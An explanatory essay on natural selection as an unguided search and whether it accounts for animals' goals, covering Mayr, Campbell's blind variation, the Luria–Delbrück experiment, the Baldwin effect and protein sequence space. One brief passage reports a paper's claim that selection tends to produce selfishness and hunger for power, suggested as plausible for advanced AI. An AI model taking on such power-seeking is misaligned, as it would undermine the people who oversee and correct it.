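# Evolution as a blind search, and whether it explains the goals of intelligent animals

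## Natural selection, search, and the question about goals

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common in a population over generations. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea in 1858, and Darwin argued for it at length in *On the Origin of Species* a year later. Writers often describe it as a search that nobody directed. Over some three and a half billion years, mutation and selection have produced a vast number of organisms, few of which survived. Some of the survivors pursue goals. Rats work for food, warblers fly south ahead of winter, and people save for a pension. Whether the search explains these goals depends on how selection works and on which question about the goals one is asking.

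Before Darwin, people usually credited a designer with anything in nature that looked purposeful. William Paley gave the best-known version of this argument in 1802. He argued that anyone who finds a watch infers a watchmaker, and that an eye, whose parts are arranged for seeing, calls for the same inference. Darwin instead proposed a long run of small improvements. A light-sensitive patch gives its owner a slight advantage, a better patch gives a little more, and after a great many rounds of selection the patch has become an eye. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) calls Darwin's theory the first and only scientific alternative to the argument from design. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out that showing a theory could explain something falls short of explaining it. Likewise, a plausible story in which selection produces a goal-seeking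 animal does not establish that the goals of actual animals arose that way.

### How selection works

Darwin illustrated natural selection with wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more cubs, which tend to have long legs too. After many generations, most of the wolves are long-legged. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three conditions: individuals differ in body and behaviour, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents pass some of that success on to their offspring. These conditions can hold for other species and other traits, including what an animal wants. If wolves differ in what they want, and those differences are heritable and affect how many cubs they raise, then selection can act on them.

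The *genotype* is the genetic make-up that an organism inherits. The *phenotype* is the organism that develops from it in a particular environment, including its legs, hormones and habits. Wolves starve or breed because of their phenotypes, but they pass on a genotype through egg and sperm. Changes to the phenotype during life mostly don't alter the genotype passed on. A wolf that grows strong by running does not encode that strength in the DNA of its germ cells, and the evolutionary biologist Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, thought such inheritance "quite unthinkable" given how genetic information travels. Biologists have since added other channels of inheritance. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, list epigenetic inheritance, parents' effects on their young, and culture. An animal's goals belong to its phenotype. They depend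 on how its nervous system developed, and selection can change them over generations only to the extent that something heritable affects that development.

For a gene that comes in two versions, A and a, the bookkeeping fits on one line. Let p be the share of A among all copies in the population, and q = 1 − p the share of a. Let D, H and R stand for the fitness of individuals with two copies of A, one copy, and none. With random mating, the share of A in the next generation is

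p′ = (Dp² + Hpq) / (Dp² + 2Hpq + Rq²)

The top counts the copies of A that parents pass on, and the bottom counts all copies. Suppose that A lengthens a wolf's legs a little and starts at 1 per cent, with D = 1.2, H = 1.1 and R = 1. One generation later A is at about 1.1 per cent, a change too small to notice by watching the pack. If we ignore chance, repeating this step takes A to half of all copies in about fifty generations and to 99 per cent in about a hundred. Selection can also keep a population stable. If individuals with one copy of each version do best, so that H is larger than both D and R, neither version disappears. Darwin applied his theory to a stable mixture in plant species that keep two forms of flower, and he thought the mixture useful because it promotes crossing between plants.

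D, H and R measure *fitness*, which is the expected contribution of a heritable type to later generations, compared with its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes the view that most philosophers of biology accept, that fitness is a probabilistic disposition, something like fragility. A fit wolf may be killed by a falling tree before it breeds, just as a fragile glass may never break. Differences in fitness therefore explain differences in offspring, with some probability, rather than merely restating them. Defining fitness by expected offspring thus answers the old complaint that "the fittest leave the most offspring" is empty because "the fittest" simply means those that leave the most offspring.

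The phrase "later generations" matters as well. A bird that lays more eggs than it can feed may lose every chick, while a neighbour with a smaller clutch raises them all. Steady reproduction also matters. Suppose one type of annual plant leaves two offspring every year and another alternates between one and three. Both average two, but over two years the steady type multiplies by four and the erratic one by three. Philosophers still argue over a formula that would cover all such cases, but this causes little trouble when fitness is used in a particular comparison, where a biologist can say which features of reproduction matter.

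### Evolution as a search

A search is a procedure that generates candidates, tests them and keeps some of them. Its *search space* is the set of all candidates it could generate. Someone who has forgotten the code to a three-dial bicycle lock can search a space of a thousand codes by setting the dials, pulling, and repeating until the lock opens.

In evolution the candidates are genotypes, and the space is, for instance, all genomes of a given length. Mutation generates new candidates by changing DNA, and sexual reproduction generates more by shuffling what the parents carry. Each genotype contributes to a phenotype, which is tested by whether it finds food, escapes predators and mates. A type that leaves descendants is still there in the next round, in more copies if it did well. Each round starts from what the last one kept, which biologists call *cumulative selection*. This differs greatly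 from the bicycle lock, which stays just as shut with two digits right as with none, because even a slightly better eye helps an animal immediately.

Evolution has no counterpart to the person who wants the lock open. *Without Miracles*, a book on selection as an explanation, quotes the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux, who finds selection appealing because its two steps supply a material mechanism "totally devoid of 'intentional' aspects". As Mayr stressed, mutations do not arise because they would help. This is mainly what people mean when they call the search blind, although the word has several senses. Nobody fixes the test in advance either, and it can change as the candidates change. Peahens choose among peacocks, for example, so their preferences are the test a peacock's tail faces, and those preferences evolve along with the tails. "Search" is therefore an apt word for generating,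 testing and keeping candidates, but it is misleading if it suggests that something was being looked for.

Natural selection acts on what a phenotype does and how that turns out. If two animals reach the same food equally often and with equal effort and risk, one by a fixed reflex and the other by picturing the food and working out a route, they do equally well under selection. An animal with something like a plan gains an advantage only where planning changes the results.

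### Two kinds of explanation

Mayr drew his most influential distinction, between *proximate* and *ultimate* causes, from a warbler that began its migration from his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes of its departure. The bird eats insects and would starve if it stayed the winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain cues, while the screech owl nesting next to it does not respond to them. The days had shortened below the length at which the warbler becomes ready to leave. And a cold air mass had arrived that day with northerly winds. The shorter days and the cold air, acting on the bird's physiology, are the proximate causes, which explain the departure by the mechanism at work in the animal now. The winter shortage of food and the bird's genetic constitution are the ultimate causes, which explain it by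 the past selection that favoured the mechanism.

Mayr thought that many heated arguments in biology came from confusing the two. In one of his examples, earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Then an experimenter fed thyroid gland to very young tadpoles, and they grew legs even though they could not live on land. This showed what triggers leg growth, but it did not refute the claim that legs evolved because they helped on land. Nobody could have learned about the thyroid's role from that claim.

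In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), distinguished four questions about any behaviour: what causes it now, how it develops during the animal's life, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. The first two questions concern proximate causes, and the last two concern ultimate causes.

A hungry rat in a chamber with a lever that releases a little sugar will press it steadily after a few accidental presses. The immediate causes include an empty stomach, the taste of sugar and activity in certain brain circuits. The habit developed because earlier presses brought sugar. The ultimate explanation lies in the rat's ancestry. Sweet foods tend to carry energy, so among the rat's ancestors, those that liked sweetness and repeated whatever had brought it presumably fed better and left more young.

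However, the rat's ancestors never encountered a lever. Past selection can explain why the rat works for sugar and can learn from success. It cannot by itself explain why this rat presses this lever, because the rat learned to do so during an afternoon in the chamber. So the claim that selection explains the rat's goal may hold for getting sugar but, without further explanation, not for pressing the lever.

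Laland and colleagues criticise the split between proximate and ultimate explanations. They accept it for migration, which does not alter the seasons the birds respond to, but object to it where a behaviour changes the conditions under which later generations live. Earthworms alter the soil, for example, and the altered soil then affects selection on earthworms. Similarly, people planted crops, which favoured genes that help digest starch. In such cases a behaviour, even a learned one, is among the causes of later selection, so it belongs in the ultimate explanation too. This is a good reason not to treat learning and culture as merely mechanisms produced by selection. The proximate and ultimate questions are still different, though, and they are easy to separate for the rat in its chamber.

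### The claim, and three ways to account for goals

The claim has two parts. The first is that evolution searched a very large space of possible organisms with little or no guidance, and the second is that this process explains the goals of intelligent animals. Even if the first is true, something other than evolution might explain most of an animal's goals. Evolution might also explain those goals very well if its search was more constrained.

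Selection's lack of purpose also does not imply that its products have none. Mayr wrote that individual animals act purposefully but that historical processes cannot. In his view, a migrating bird or an animal avoiding a predator acts purposefully because it carries a program, partly genetic and partly filled in by learning. He called the result "a purely mechanistic purposiveness". This is a loose standard for having a goal, and a stricter one would exclude some of his examples. It still leaves open the question of where the goals come from.

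One answer is that selection produced these goals directly. Animals that pursued food, mates and safety, and kept at it when the usual route failed, left more descendants than animals that did not, so pursuing goals spread along with the particular goals. If this is right, an animal's goals should fit its ancestors' way of life, and a species whose ancestors never ate anything sweet should not work for sugar. Animals should also have heritable differences in what they pursue, and these should affect how many young they leave. Some goals should appear even in animals that had no chance to learn them. Mayr's example is the cowbird, which is raised by other species but seeks out young cowbirds once it is independent, though it has never seen one. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on what natural selection can teach about advanced AI, extends this reasoning well beyond the evidence from animals.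 It argues that alien life would almost certainly trace back to selection too, so it may share human selfishness and hunger for power. The paper infers this from the competitiveness of selection and presents it only as plausible.

Another answer is that learning and culture set most goals within a lifetime. In another of Mayr's examples, a newly hatched goose accepts the first moving object it can follow as its parent. The goose inherits the capacity to fix on something, and experience determines what it fixes on. This answer would be supported if animals with much the same genes, raised differently, pursued different goals and kept pursuing them after the circumstances that taught them had gone. Among humans, the same pattern would appear between societies.

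A defender of selection can reply that the goose's capacity evolved. It did, but how much selection explains depends on how narrow that capacity is. Mayr held that even an open program specifies the range of what an animal can learn. If the range is narrow, selection explains most of the result and experience fills in a detail. If an animal could come to value almost anything, selection would explain why it has goals but very little about which ones it has. Biologists disagree about culture along similar lines. Some treat imitation and teaching as proximate mechanisms that themselves need an evolutionary explanation. Others, as Laland and colleagues report, think cultural evolution can itself produce design, for instance in institutions and norms. In *Multilevel Evolutionary Developmental Optimization (MEDO)*, a theoretical account of preferences, Safron (2019) asks how goals vary between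 species and between individuals, and these are the two comparisons to make. Large differences between species with little variation within each would fit the selection answer, while small differences between species with wide variation within each would fit learning and culture.

The remaining answer is that intelligence brings goals with it, whatever produced the intelligence. On this view, anything that can foresee the results of its actions and choose among them must already favour some results over others, and will come to want the means to them. Natural selection would then explain animals' goals only by explaining their intelligence. This answer would be more plausible if goals followed intelligence more closely than ancestry, with equally intelligent species pursuing the same things despite very different ways of life. An intelligent system that pursued goals although nobody had selected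 or trained it to pursue anything would be stronger support. A system that understood a great deal and pursued nothing would be strong evidence against this answer. Animals are poor evidence because every intelligent animal studied so far is a product of natural selection, and we would expect them to have goals whether selection had favoured the goals themselves or only the intelligence.

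## In what sense evolution is blind

Writers who call evolution blind may mean at least four things. They may mean that evolution has no foresight, so a trait spreads because of what it does for its bearers now, not because their descendants will need it. They may mean that variation has no bias towards what an organism needs, so a drought does not make mutations for drought resistance more likely. They may also mean that nobody chooses which variants survive, or that all variants are equally likely to arise.

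Some variants are more likely to arise than others. When cells copy DNA, they swap chemically similar bases for each other more often than dissimilar ones. Stretches in which a short sequence repeats many times are especially error-prone, because the copying machinery slips and adds or drops a repeat. Phenotypes differ even more in how likely they are to arise. A single mutation can give a fruit fly legs in place of antennae, but no single mutation could give it wheels.

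None of the other claims requires all variants to be equally likely. A loaded die that lands on six half the time is no more likely to do so when the player needs a six. The other claims are also largely independent of one another. A dog breeder who wants shorter legs looks ahead and chooses, but her wish doesn't make short-legged puppies more common, so breeding combines foresight and choice with variation that isn't biased toward the breeder's goal. The claim that nobody chooses needs qualifying, because peahens choose their mates. Since they don't choose the tails that peacocks will have in a thousand generations, the defensible version is that nobody selects variants for the sake of where the lineage will end up.

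### Blind variation and selective retention

A conditional probability makes the claim about need exact. Let M be the event that a particular mutation arises. Let B be the fact that this mutation would help its bearer, and let C stand for the physical conditions that affect mutation in general, such as the surrounding DNA sequence, radiation and the state of the cell's repair machinery. Variation is blind with respect to M if

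P(M | B, C) = P(M | not B, C)

Suppose a mutation for resistance to a virus occurs once in every hundred million cell divisions in a flask without the virus. Variation is blind if the mutation occurs at the same rate in a flask with the virus. Another mutation could be a thousand times as common in both flasks, and variation would still be blind, because the equation only compares each mutation's rate in one flask with its own rate in the other.

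The conditions in C matter because hardship can raise the rate of all mutations. If starvation makes every mutation ten times as frequent, starving bacteria will produce more helpful mutations, but also more useless ones. A researcher can check this by also counting a mutation that wouldn't help the starving cells. Variation is still blind if both kinds rise tenfold, but not if only the helpful kind rises.

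The psychologist Donald Campbell chose the word "blind" over "random" for this reason. In 1960 he proposed that all gains in knowledge, from an animal's trial and error to scientific discovery, come from "blind variation and selective retention". This process requires a way to produce variants, a consistent test that selects some of them, and a way to preserve and copy those that pass. The variants do not have to be equally probable. A radar beam, for example, sweeps the sky in a fixed order, but its search is blind because where it points next does not depend on where the aircraft is. Campbell also allowed for shortcuts, such as an animal using sight to find its way instead of bumping into things, but he held that any such shortcut embodies knowledge gained through earlier blind variation and selection. This argument matters because organisms can influence their own evolution.

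### The Luria–Delbrück experiment

When a virus attacks a flask of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears as the bacteria die. Hours or days later it often turns cloudy again with bacteria that resist the virus and pass their resistance on. Some early researchers thought that contact with the virus had made a few bacteria resistant. Others thought that a few had mutated beforehand and the virus had killed the rest. Testing the survivors could not show which was right, because their offspring would be resistant either way. Luria and Delbrück (1943, *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*) settled the question for one bacterium and one virus by measuring how much the number of survivors varied between cultures.

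They started each culture of *Escherichia coli* with 50 to 500 bacteria, few enough that probably none were resistant. They let the culture grow to a hundred million or more, spread some or all of it on a plate with an excess of virus, and counted the colonies that appeared. Each colony came from one resistant bacterium.

Suppose the virus induces the resistance. Every bacterium then has the same small chance of surviving, independently of the others. With 200 million bacteria and a chance of one in 20 million, a culture would have ten survivors on average. Counts of many independent, unlikely events follow a Poisson distribution, whose *variance* (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. Most cultures would therefore have between about four and sixteen survivors.

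Now suppose resistance arises by spontaneous mutation while the culture is growing. A mutant passes its resistance to all its descendants, so earlier mutations leave more resistant bacteria. A bacterium that mutates with ten doublings still to go leaves 1,024 resistant descendants, and one that mutates with two to go leaves four. In *Historical Highlight*, a short account of the experiment, Greenspan and Kukan (2024) call the early case a "jackpot".

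The effect is easiest to calculate if all cells divide in step. Let N be the final number of bacteria and μ the chance of mutation at each division. With k doublings to go, the culture contains N/2ᵏ bacteria, so we expect μN/2ᵏ mutations, each of which leaves 2ᵏ resistant bacteria. Every generation therefore adds the same amount, μN, to the mean. The variance, however, depends on the square of the number of resistant bacteria each mutation leaves, so a generation adds μN × 2ᵏ to it, and most of the variance comes from the rare early mutations. Over g generations, the mean is gμN and the variance is roughly 2ᵍμN. After twenty doublings, the variance is about fifty thousand times the mean.

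That figure is for an infinite number of cultures. A few dozen cultures will probably include none with a very early mutation. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, where a few dozen plays will probably not hit the jackpot. They therefore calculated a smaller variance for the number of cultures they had, but it was still many times the mean.

They first took ten samples from a single culture to check that their counting method did not cause the variation. They then counted survivors in separate cultures. The table shows the three checks and four of the experiments.

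| What they counted | Mean number resistant | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
| 10 samples from one culture | 51.4 | 27 |
| 10 samples from one culture | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 20 separate cultures | 11.35 | 694 |
| 12 separate cultures | 30 | 6,620 |
| 19 separate cultures | 3.8 | 40.8 |
| 87 separate cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 |

In the set of twenty cultures, eleven samples contained no resistant bacteria, while one contained 107. Luria and Delbrück plated the 87 cultures whole, and found no resistant bacteria in 29, one in 17, and more than 200 in four. If the virus had induced resistance at a fixed rate, with an average of 28.6 survivors per culture, the chance of finding none in a given culture would have been less than one in a trillion.

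The experiment thus ruled out the hypothesis that all the resistance was induced, but not that some of it was. *Luria-Delbrück, revisited* (Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues, 2017) refitted the data from the two largest experiments with three models: all mutations spontaneous, all induced, and a mixture. In the larger experiment, with 100 cultures, the all-induced model failed by an enormous margin, but the all-spontaneous model was only two to three times as probable as the mixture. None of the models fitted the other experiment well, because too many of its 87 cultures had very high counts of resistant bacteria. Holmes and colleagues suggest contamination or some further process as possible causes. Luria and Delbrück had also noticed the excess and wondered whether actively growing bacteria mutate more.

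Odds of two or three to one don't rule out some induced resistance, but they aren't evidence of it. *Evidence for Retromutagenesis as a Mechanism for Adaptive Mutation in Escherichia coli* describes how researchers later isolated resistant mutants from cultures that had never been exposed to the selecting agent, by testing some siblings and breeding from the others.

Luria and Delbrück were right to leave open whether their result was the general rule. Many bacteria have CRISPR-Cas systems, which copy a short piece of an invading virus's DNA into the bacterium's own genome and use the copy to recognise that virus later. The bacterium's descendants inherit the immunity. Encountering the virus therefore makes a helpful, heritable change more likely, so the equation for blind variation does not hold. According to Greenspan and Kukan, about half of bacteria have such a system, and the strain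 that Luria and Delbrück used happened to lack a working one.

### Challenges to blind mutation

The best-known challenge came 45 years later, when Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller (1988), in *The origin of mutants*, described experiments suggesting that bacteria may be able to choose which mutations occur. They put *E. coli* that could not digest lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. Mutants that could digest lactose kept appearing for days, although the cells could hardly grow and so, on the usual view, should have produced few new mutants. According to Discover's *Survival of the Mutable*, the number of these mutants was what one would expect if the cells had divided a hundred times.

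Researchers have since proposed two main explanations, working mostly with a later version of the experiment that Cairns refined with Patricia Foster. In it, the lactose gene is faulty but leaky, so it still works very slightly. One explanation is that starvation raises the mutation rate. The other is that some cells carry extra copies of the leaky gene. With several copies, a cell can digest enough lactose to grow slowly, and each new copy is another place where a repairing mutation can occur. A cell with more than twenty times the usual number of copies can live on lactose without any repair.

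Hastings, Slack and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Amplification and Point Mutation Are Independent Mechanisms*, argued that stress causes amplification and point mutation separately. A companion summary, *In Times of Stress, Mutate Early and Often* (2004), notes that many useless mutations also occur, as one would expect if starvation raises mutation rates generally. By contrast, *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* reports evidence from a different bacterium that duplications arose during ordinary growth, before any starvation. Two other methods had supported this conclusion, and so did a Luria–Delbrück test, in which the number of mutants varied widely between cultures.

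Researchers still dispute how much each process contributes. But *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* stresses that, on both explanations, mutations occur independently of their effect on fitness. Starvation belongs among the conditions in C. It can change how many mutations occur without making helpful ones in particular more likely, so the lactose experiments give no good reason to abandon the view that variation is blind.

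A more recent challenge came in 2022, when Grey Monroe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* has about half as many mutations within genes as in the DNA around them, and about two-thirds fewer in essential genes. They had grown plants for generations under conditions that kept selection weak, so they did not think selection explained the difference. They proposed that chemical marks on the proteins that package active genes are associated with better protection or repair of the DNA.

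Haoxuan Liu and Jianzhi Zhang replied that the data contained far more mutations than the original sequencing studies of the same plants had found. The extra mutations had low sequencing quality and clustered in runs of a single repeated base, where sequencing machines often err. These doubtful mutations alone could produce the reported pattern. Liu and Zhang found no such pattern in yeast, and none in humans once they had allowed for other differences between genes. Long Wang, Laurence Hurst and others raised similar doubts in *Nature* in 2023. Monroe and colleagues stood by their main conclusion, but the pattern needs confirmation from cleaner data before anyone relies on it heavily.

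Even if confirmed, the pattern would be a modest exception. It would mean that past selection had favoured better repair where errors usually do harm, biasing mutations away from harm on average. That would add to the evidence that mutations are not all equally likely, but it would not show that they respond to present need. A plant short of water would be no more likely to produce the particular mutation that helps it in a drought.

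### What can guide evolution without foresight

Mutation produces differences in DNA. Development is one of several processes that determine which of these become differences between organisms, and which of those selection favours. Adult centipedes, for instance, always have an odd number of pairs of legs, although nothing about walking seems to favour 21 pairs over 20. Their bodies develop in a way that makes even numbers very hard to produce. Biologists call this *developmental bias*. It limits or skews the variation available to selection, which may help or hinder adaptation.

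Development also hides many mutations. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* (Noble and Noble, 2017) cites experiments in which deleting any one of about 80 per cent of yeast genes made no visible difference under standard laboratory conditions. When the experimenters varied the conditions, 97 per cent of genes mattered in at least one of them. A cell that tolerates so much change can accumulate variation without much immediate harm, and some of it may be useful when conditions change.

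Selection can also shape *evolvability*, the capacity to evolve. In some bacteria, the genes for the outer surface, which a host's immune system detects, contain repeated DNA sequences that are prone to slipping during copying. A slip switches such a gene off, and a later slip can switch it back on. Seven of these switches give 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so a large population will usually contain some bacteria that the host does not yet recognise. Bacteria with such switches presumably outlived those without them because hosts had kept changing their defences for a very long time.

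This complicates the claim that variation has no bias towards need, because mutations in these genes are both more common and more often useful than mutations elsewhere in the genome. But a particular mutation is no more likely to occur when the bacterium needs it. Past selection has concentrated variation where it used to be useful, and this will help only as long as future conditions resemble past ones.

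Animals' behaviour also affects selection. A male finch reached one of the Galápagos islands from another more than 100 kilometres away and bred with a resident of a different species. From the second generation on, their descendants bred only among themselves, and within three generations they formed a separate lineage. The finches did not intend to found a lineage, but their choice of mates determined which genes came together. Animals also choose where they live or alter their surroundings, as earthworms alter soil. This is called *niche construction*. An animal that moves to a colder valley for food exposes its descendants to selection for warmer fur.

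Learning can work in the same way. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and others pointed out that animals that learn to cope with a new problem survive long enough for selection to favour heritable traits that make coping easier. Learning changes which genes selection favours, but what the animals learn does not pass into their genes. This is called the *Baldwin effect*, and Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in 1987 with a simple simulation.

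Their simulated organisms had twenty on-off switches. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible settings benefited the organism, and having nineteen switches right was worth no more than having none right. Each switch had a gene that fixed it correctly, fixed it wrongly or left it open to learning. At the start, a quarter of the genes were correct, a quarter were wrong and half were open. Each of the 1,000 organisms could make up to 1,000 random guesses at its open switches during its life, and it stopped if it found the good setting. An organism with n guesses left over had a reproductive weight of 1 + 19n/1000, so one that found the setting almost at once had about twenty times the weight of one that never found it.

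Without learning, evolution has almost no chance of finding the right setting. A partly correct setting gives no advantage, so selection cannot build on it, and if an organism were born with the right one, mating would break up the combination. With learning, an organism can succeed as long as none of its genes is fixed wrongly, which is true of about three of the first thousand organisms. Such an organism with ten open switches has 1,024 possible settings to try, and a thousand guesses give it a better than even chance of finding the right one. One with nine open switches will usually find it sooner and so leave more offspring. Learning therefore lets selection favor organisms with more switches fixed correctly. Over fifty generations, the wrong versions nearly disappeared and the correct ones spread to more than half of all genes. Many genes stayed open, because once learning is quick there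 is little advantage in fixing the last few.

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation shows that learning can guide selection even though every mutation is blind and nothing an organism learns enters its genes. They chose a problem that shows the effect at its strongest, with a single solution that never changes. In other settings learning can slow evolution, because selection acts only weakly against a poor gene when animals can compensate for it by learning.

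### Breeding and other guided search

Breeding differs from all of these processes because the breeder has a result in mind. Breeders of short-legged dogs can keep the shortest-legged puppies even if short legs are a nuisance to the dogs, and they can accept several disappointing generations because they expect a good one later. In nature, a variant that lowers fitness now usually disappears, even if it might have become valuable later. Richard Dawkins's computer program that turns gibberish into a line from *Hamlet* resembles breeding because it compares every candidate with the finished line. Dawkins acknowledged that evolution has no such distant target.

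A search can also be guided in how it generates candidates. An engineer strengthening a bridge works out which changes would help instead of altering girders at random. Nakashima and Kobayashi (2021), in *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, distinguish random changes, which on average do not raise fitness, from changes that follow the gradient, the direction in which fitness rises fastest. They show that following the gradient does not require foresight, or even any sense of the surroundings. In their model, each individual inherits a record of what its ancestors did and shifts its own behaviour some way towards that record. Because those ancestors all left descendants, the record over-represents behaviour that worked, so the variation is biased towards success. The model does not show how often real organisms keep such records, through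 epigenetic marks or culture.

Adaptation can be slow when variation is unguided, as Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, using a model they built with AI systems in mind. Individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions produces offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing an action equals the chance that the action succeeds. If one action succeeds 70 per cent of the time, a lineage that splits evenly grows about 8 per cent more slowly per generation than one that splits 70 to 30. If the better lineage begins as one individual in a million, selection alone will typically need about 170 generations to bring it to half the population, and about twice as many if it begins as one in a trillion. Selection cannot produce the better behaviour if no individual has it. Individuals that learn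 and pass on their improvements don't depend on the behaviour already being present, and Lo and Zhao find that those that also generate and test several variants of themselves adapt fastest, provided that learning is effective enough.

However, if the individuals in the model judge their variants by a mistaken standard, guidance leads them to the wrong behaviour, and more search gets them there sooner. A breeder can likewise make a breed worse by selecting for a fashionable feature. Natural selection has no standard that could be mistaken in this way, because it depends on the offspring that organisms actually leave.

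### The "one-eyed" watchmaker

Dawkins called natural selection a blind watchmaker, and Noble and Noble reply that the watchmaker is one-eyed. They agree that evolution has no foresight or long-term goal, and they reject intelligent design. But they hold that evolution is "at least partially directed by organisms themselves", because organisms have short-term goals and have evolved ways of using chance to reach them.

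Noble and Noble's main example is the immune system. When a foreign substance enters the body, certain immune cells begin to mutate a small part of their antibody genes about a million times as fast as usual, at around one mutation per thousand bases per division. The rest of the genome stays the same. Cells whose antibodies bind the substance multiply, and the others die. They count this as goal-directed because the system detects a problem, varies the relevant part of the genome and keeps the variants that work.

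In this example, the timing and location of the mutations do respond to need. But within the targeted stretch of DNA the mutations are still blind, because a mutation is no more likely to occur if it would improve the antibody's fit than if it would worsen it. The antibody that works emerges through selection among cells. The mutations also occur in body cells, so an animal does not pass them to its offspring. The immune system is a good example of how an organism can use blind variation for its own benefit, but it is poor evidence that species direct their evolution.

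Another of their examples does involve inheritance. Bacteria that had lost their flagella, the whip-like threads they swim with, regained them within four days through two mutations that rerouted a protein that normally controls nitrogen uptake. Noble and Noble rightly emphasise that the bacteria's existing regulatory network made such a quick repair possible. But the mutations could still have arisen by chance and spread by selection, as the researchers who ran the experiment thought. Because of the network, two mutations were enough, but it didn't make those mutations more likely when the bacteria needed them.

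Noble and Noble also argue that animals choose how to live, that ways of living can leave heritable epigenetic marks, and that animals' choices therefore have long-term evolutionary effects. They call this speculation, and the argument is incomplete because a choice can affect later generations without directing evolution, as the finch's choice did. To direct evolution, the marks would have to last and be helpful. How far organisms count as agents in a fuller sense is partly a philosophical question.

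The part of the claim that remains is that the history of life has produced organisms that influence what varies and what selection favours. Noble and Noble grant that the mechanisms for this evolved through chance variation and selection, as we would expect from Campbell's account of shortcuts. Even CRISPR, in which a useful change does follow from need, fits his account. The system cannot predict which viruses will come next, and it works because keeping a record of past attackers has been useful before. These mechanisms draw on the past, so a memory is a better image for them than an eye.

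Evolution can fairly be called "relatively unguided" in the sense that nothing in the process looks ahead, no one chooses among variants for the lineage's sake, and mutations, with a few exceptions such as CRISPR, do not respond to what would help. But variants did not all have an equal chance, and animals have played a part in the process. What animals want affects whom they mate with, where they live and what they learn, and all of these affect selection. If selection explains animals' goals, then earlier goals are part of the explanation, because they influenced selection.

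## How evolution searches a space too large to cover

Cells build proteins by linking amino acids of twenty kinds into chains. A chain of 100 amino acids, which is short for a protein, has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. A chain of 300 has about 10³⁹⁰. Whole genomes have far more possible sequences. The human genome is about three billion base pairs long, and Häggström (2005) estimates in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* that the number of DNA sequences up to that length has about 1.8 billion digits.

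Life has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible proteins. *How much of protein sequence space has been explored* (Dryden, Thomson and White, 2008) gives a high and a low estimate of the number tried. The high estimate assumes 10³⁰ bacteria with 10⁴ genes each, and that every gene turns into a completely new one every year for four billion years. That gives 4 × 10⁴³ sequences, roughly one in 10⁸⁶ of the possible proteins of 100 amino acids. The low estimate, 4 × 10²¹, assumes a billion bacterial species with a thousand genes each over the same period. That total requires all thousand genes to change every year, but the paper's stated rate is one new sequence per species per year, which would give 4 × 10¹⁸.

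Whichever of these figures is right, evolution cannot have found working proteins by trying every possibility or by picking at random. How it found them depends on how working proteins are arranged among the possibilities and how the search moves from one working protein to the next.

### The weasel program

Dawkins wrote his *Hamlet* program, usually called the weasel program, to show what cumulative selection adds to chance. Its target is the 28-character line "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". With 26 letters and a space, there are 27²⁸ (about 10⁴⁰) strings of that length. A computer typing ten million random strings a second for the age of the universe would try about 4 × 10²⁴ of them. Single-step selection, in which every attempt starts from nothing, therefore has practically no chance of finding the line.

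The program instead begins with one random string and copies it many times with occasional errors. It keeps the copy that most resembles the target, however slightly, and copies that one. In the three runs Dawkins reported in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), it reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 generations. Even with a thousand copies per generation, the longest run would have tested only 64,000 strings.

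*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) explains the saving with a simplified version in which each letter stays fixed once it is right. Each letter then takes 27 random keystrokes on average, and the whole line takes about 28 × 27 = 756. Each additional letter multiplies the number of possible strings by 27 but adds only 27 keystrokes on average.

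The objection that evolution has no such target only partly undermines the demonstration. The demonstration doesn't depend much on having a destination, because a lineage can improve step by step without one. But the target also gives every correct letter an immediate advantage, whatever the other letters are, and the demonstration depends more on this. If only the complete line counted, as only the complete setting of twenty switches counted for Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms, the program would do no better than the monkey. So cumulative selection is fast when partial success brings an advantage. Whether it does in nature depends on how proteins and bodies work, which can't be learned from a program like this.

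### Connected paths and neutral networks

The biologist John Maynard Smith took up that question for proteins in 1970. He compared their evolution to a word game in which the player changes one letter at a time and must form a word at every step: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Selection tends to remove proteins that don't work, so each step a lineage takes through the space has to leave it with a working protein.

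A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours that differ from it at one position, since each of the 100 positions has 19 alternatives. If more than about one in 1,900 of these neighbours works, a working protein has on average more than one working neighbour, and long connected paths become possible. Working proteins can therefore be extremely rare in the whole space, as long as they are common enough among the neighbours of other working proteins. The paths can also be short, because any two proteins of this length are at most 100 substitutions apart, even though there are about 10¹³⁰ such proteins.

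Protein engineers rely on this arrangement. As *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* explains, they start with a protein that has a little of the activity they want and search nearby sequences, rather than sampling the whole space at random. Their success is good evidence that at least some working proteins have better ones nearby, but it doesn't show how far the connections extend. Maynard Smith asked whether all existing proteins belong to one network with a single starting point, and how much of the space of working proteins life has reached. *Percolation in protein sequence space* returns to his questions and notes that the full set of working sequences is still unknown.

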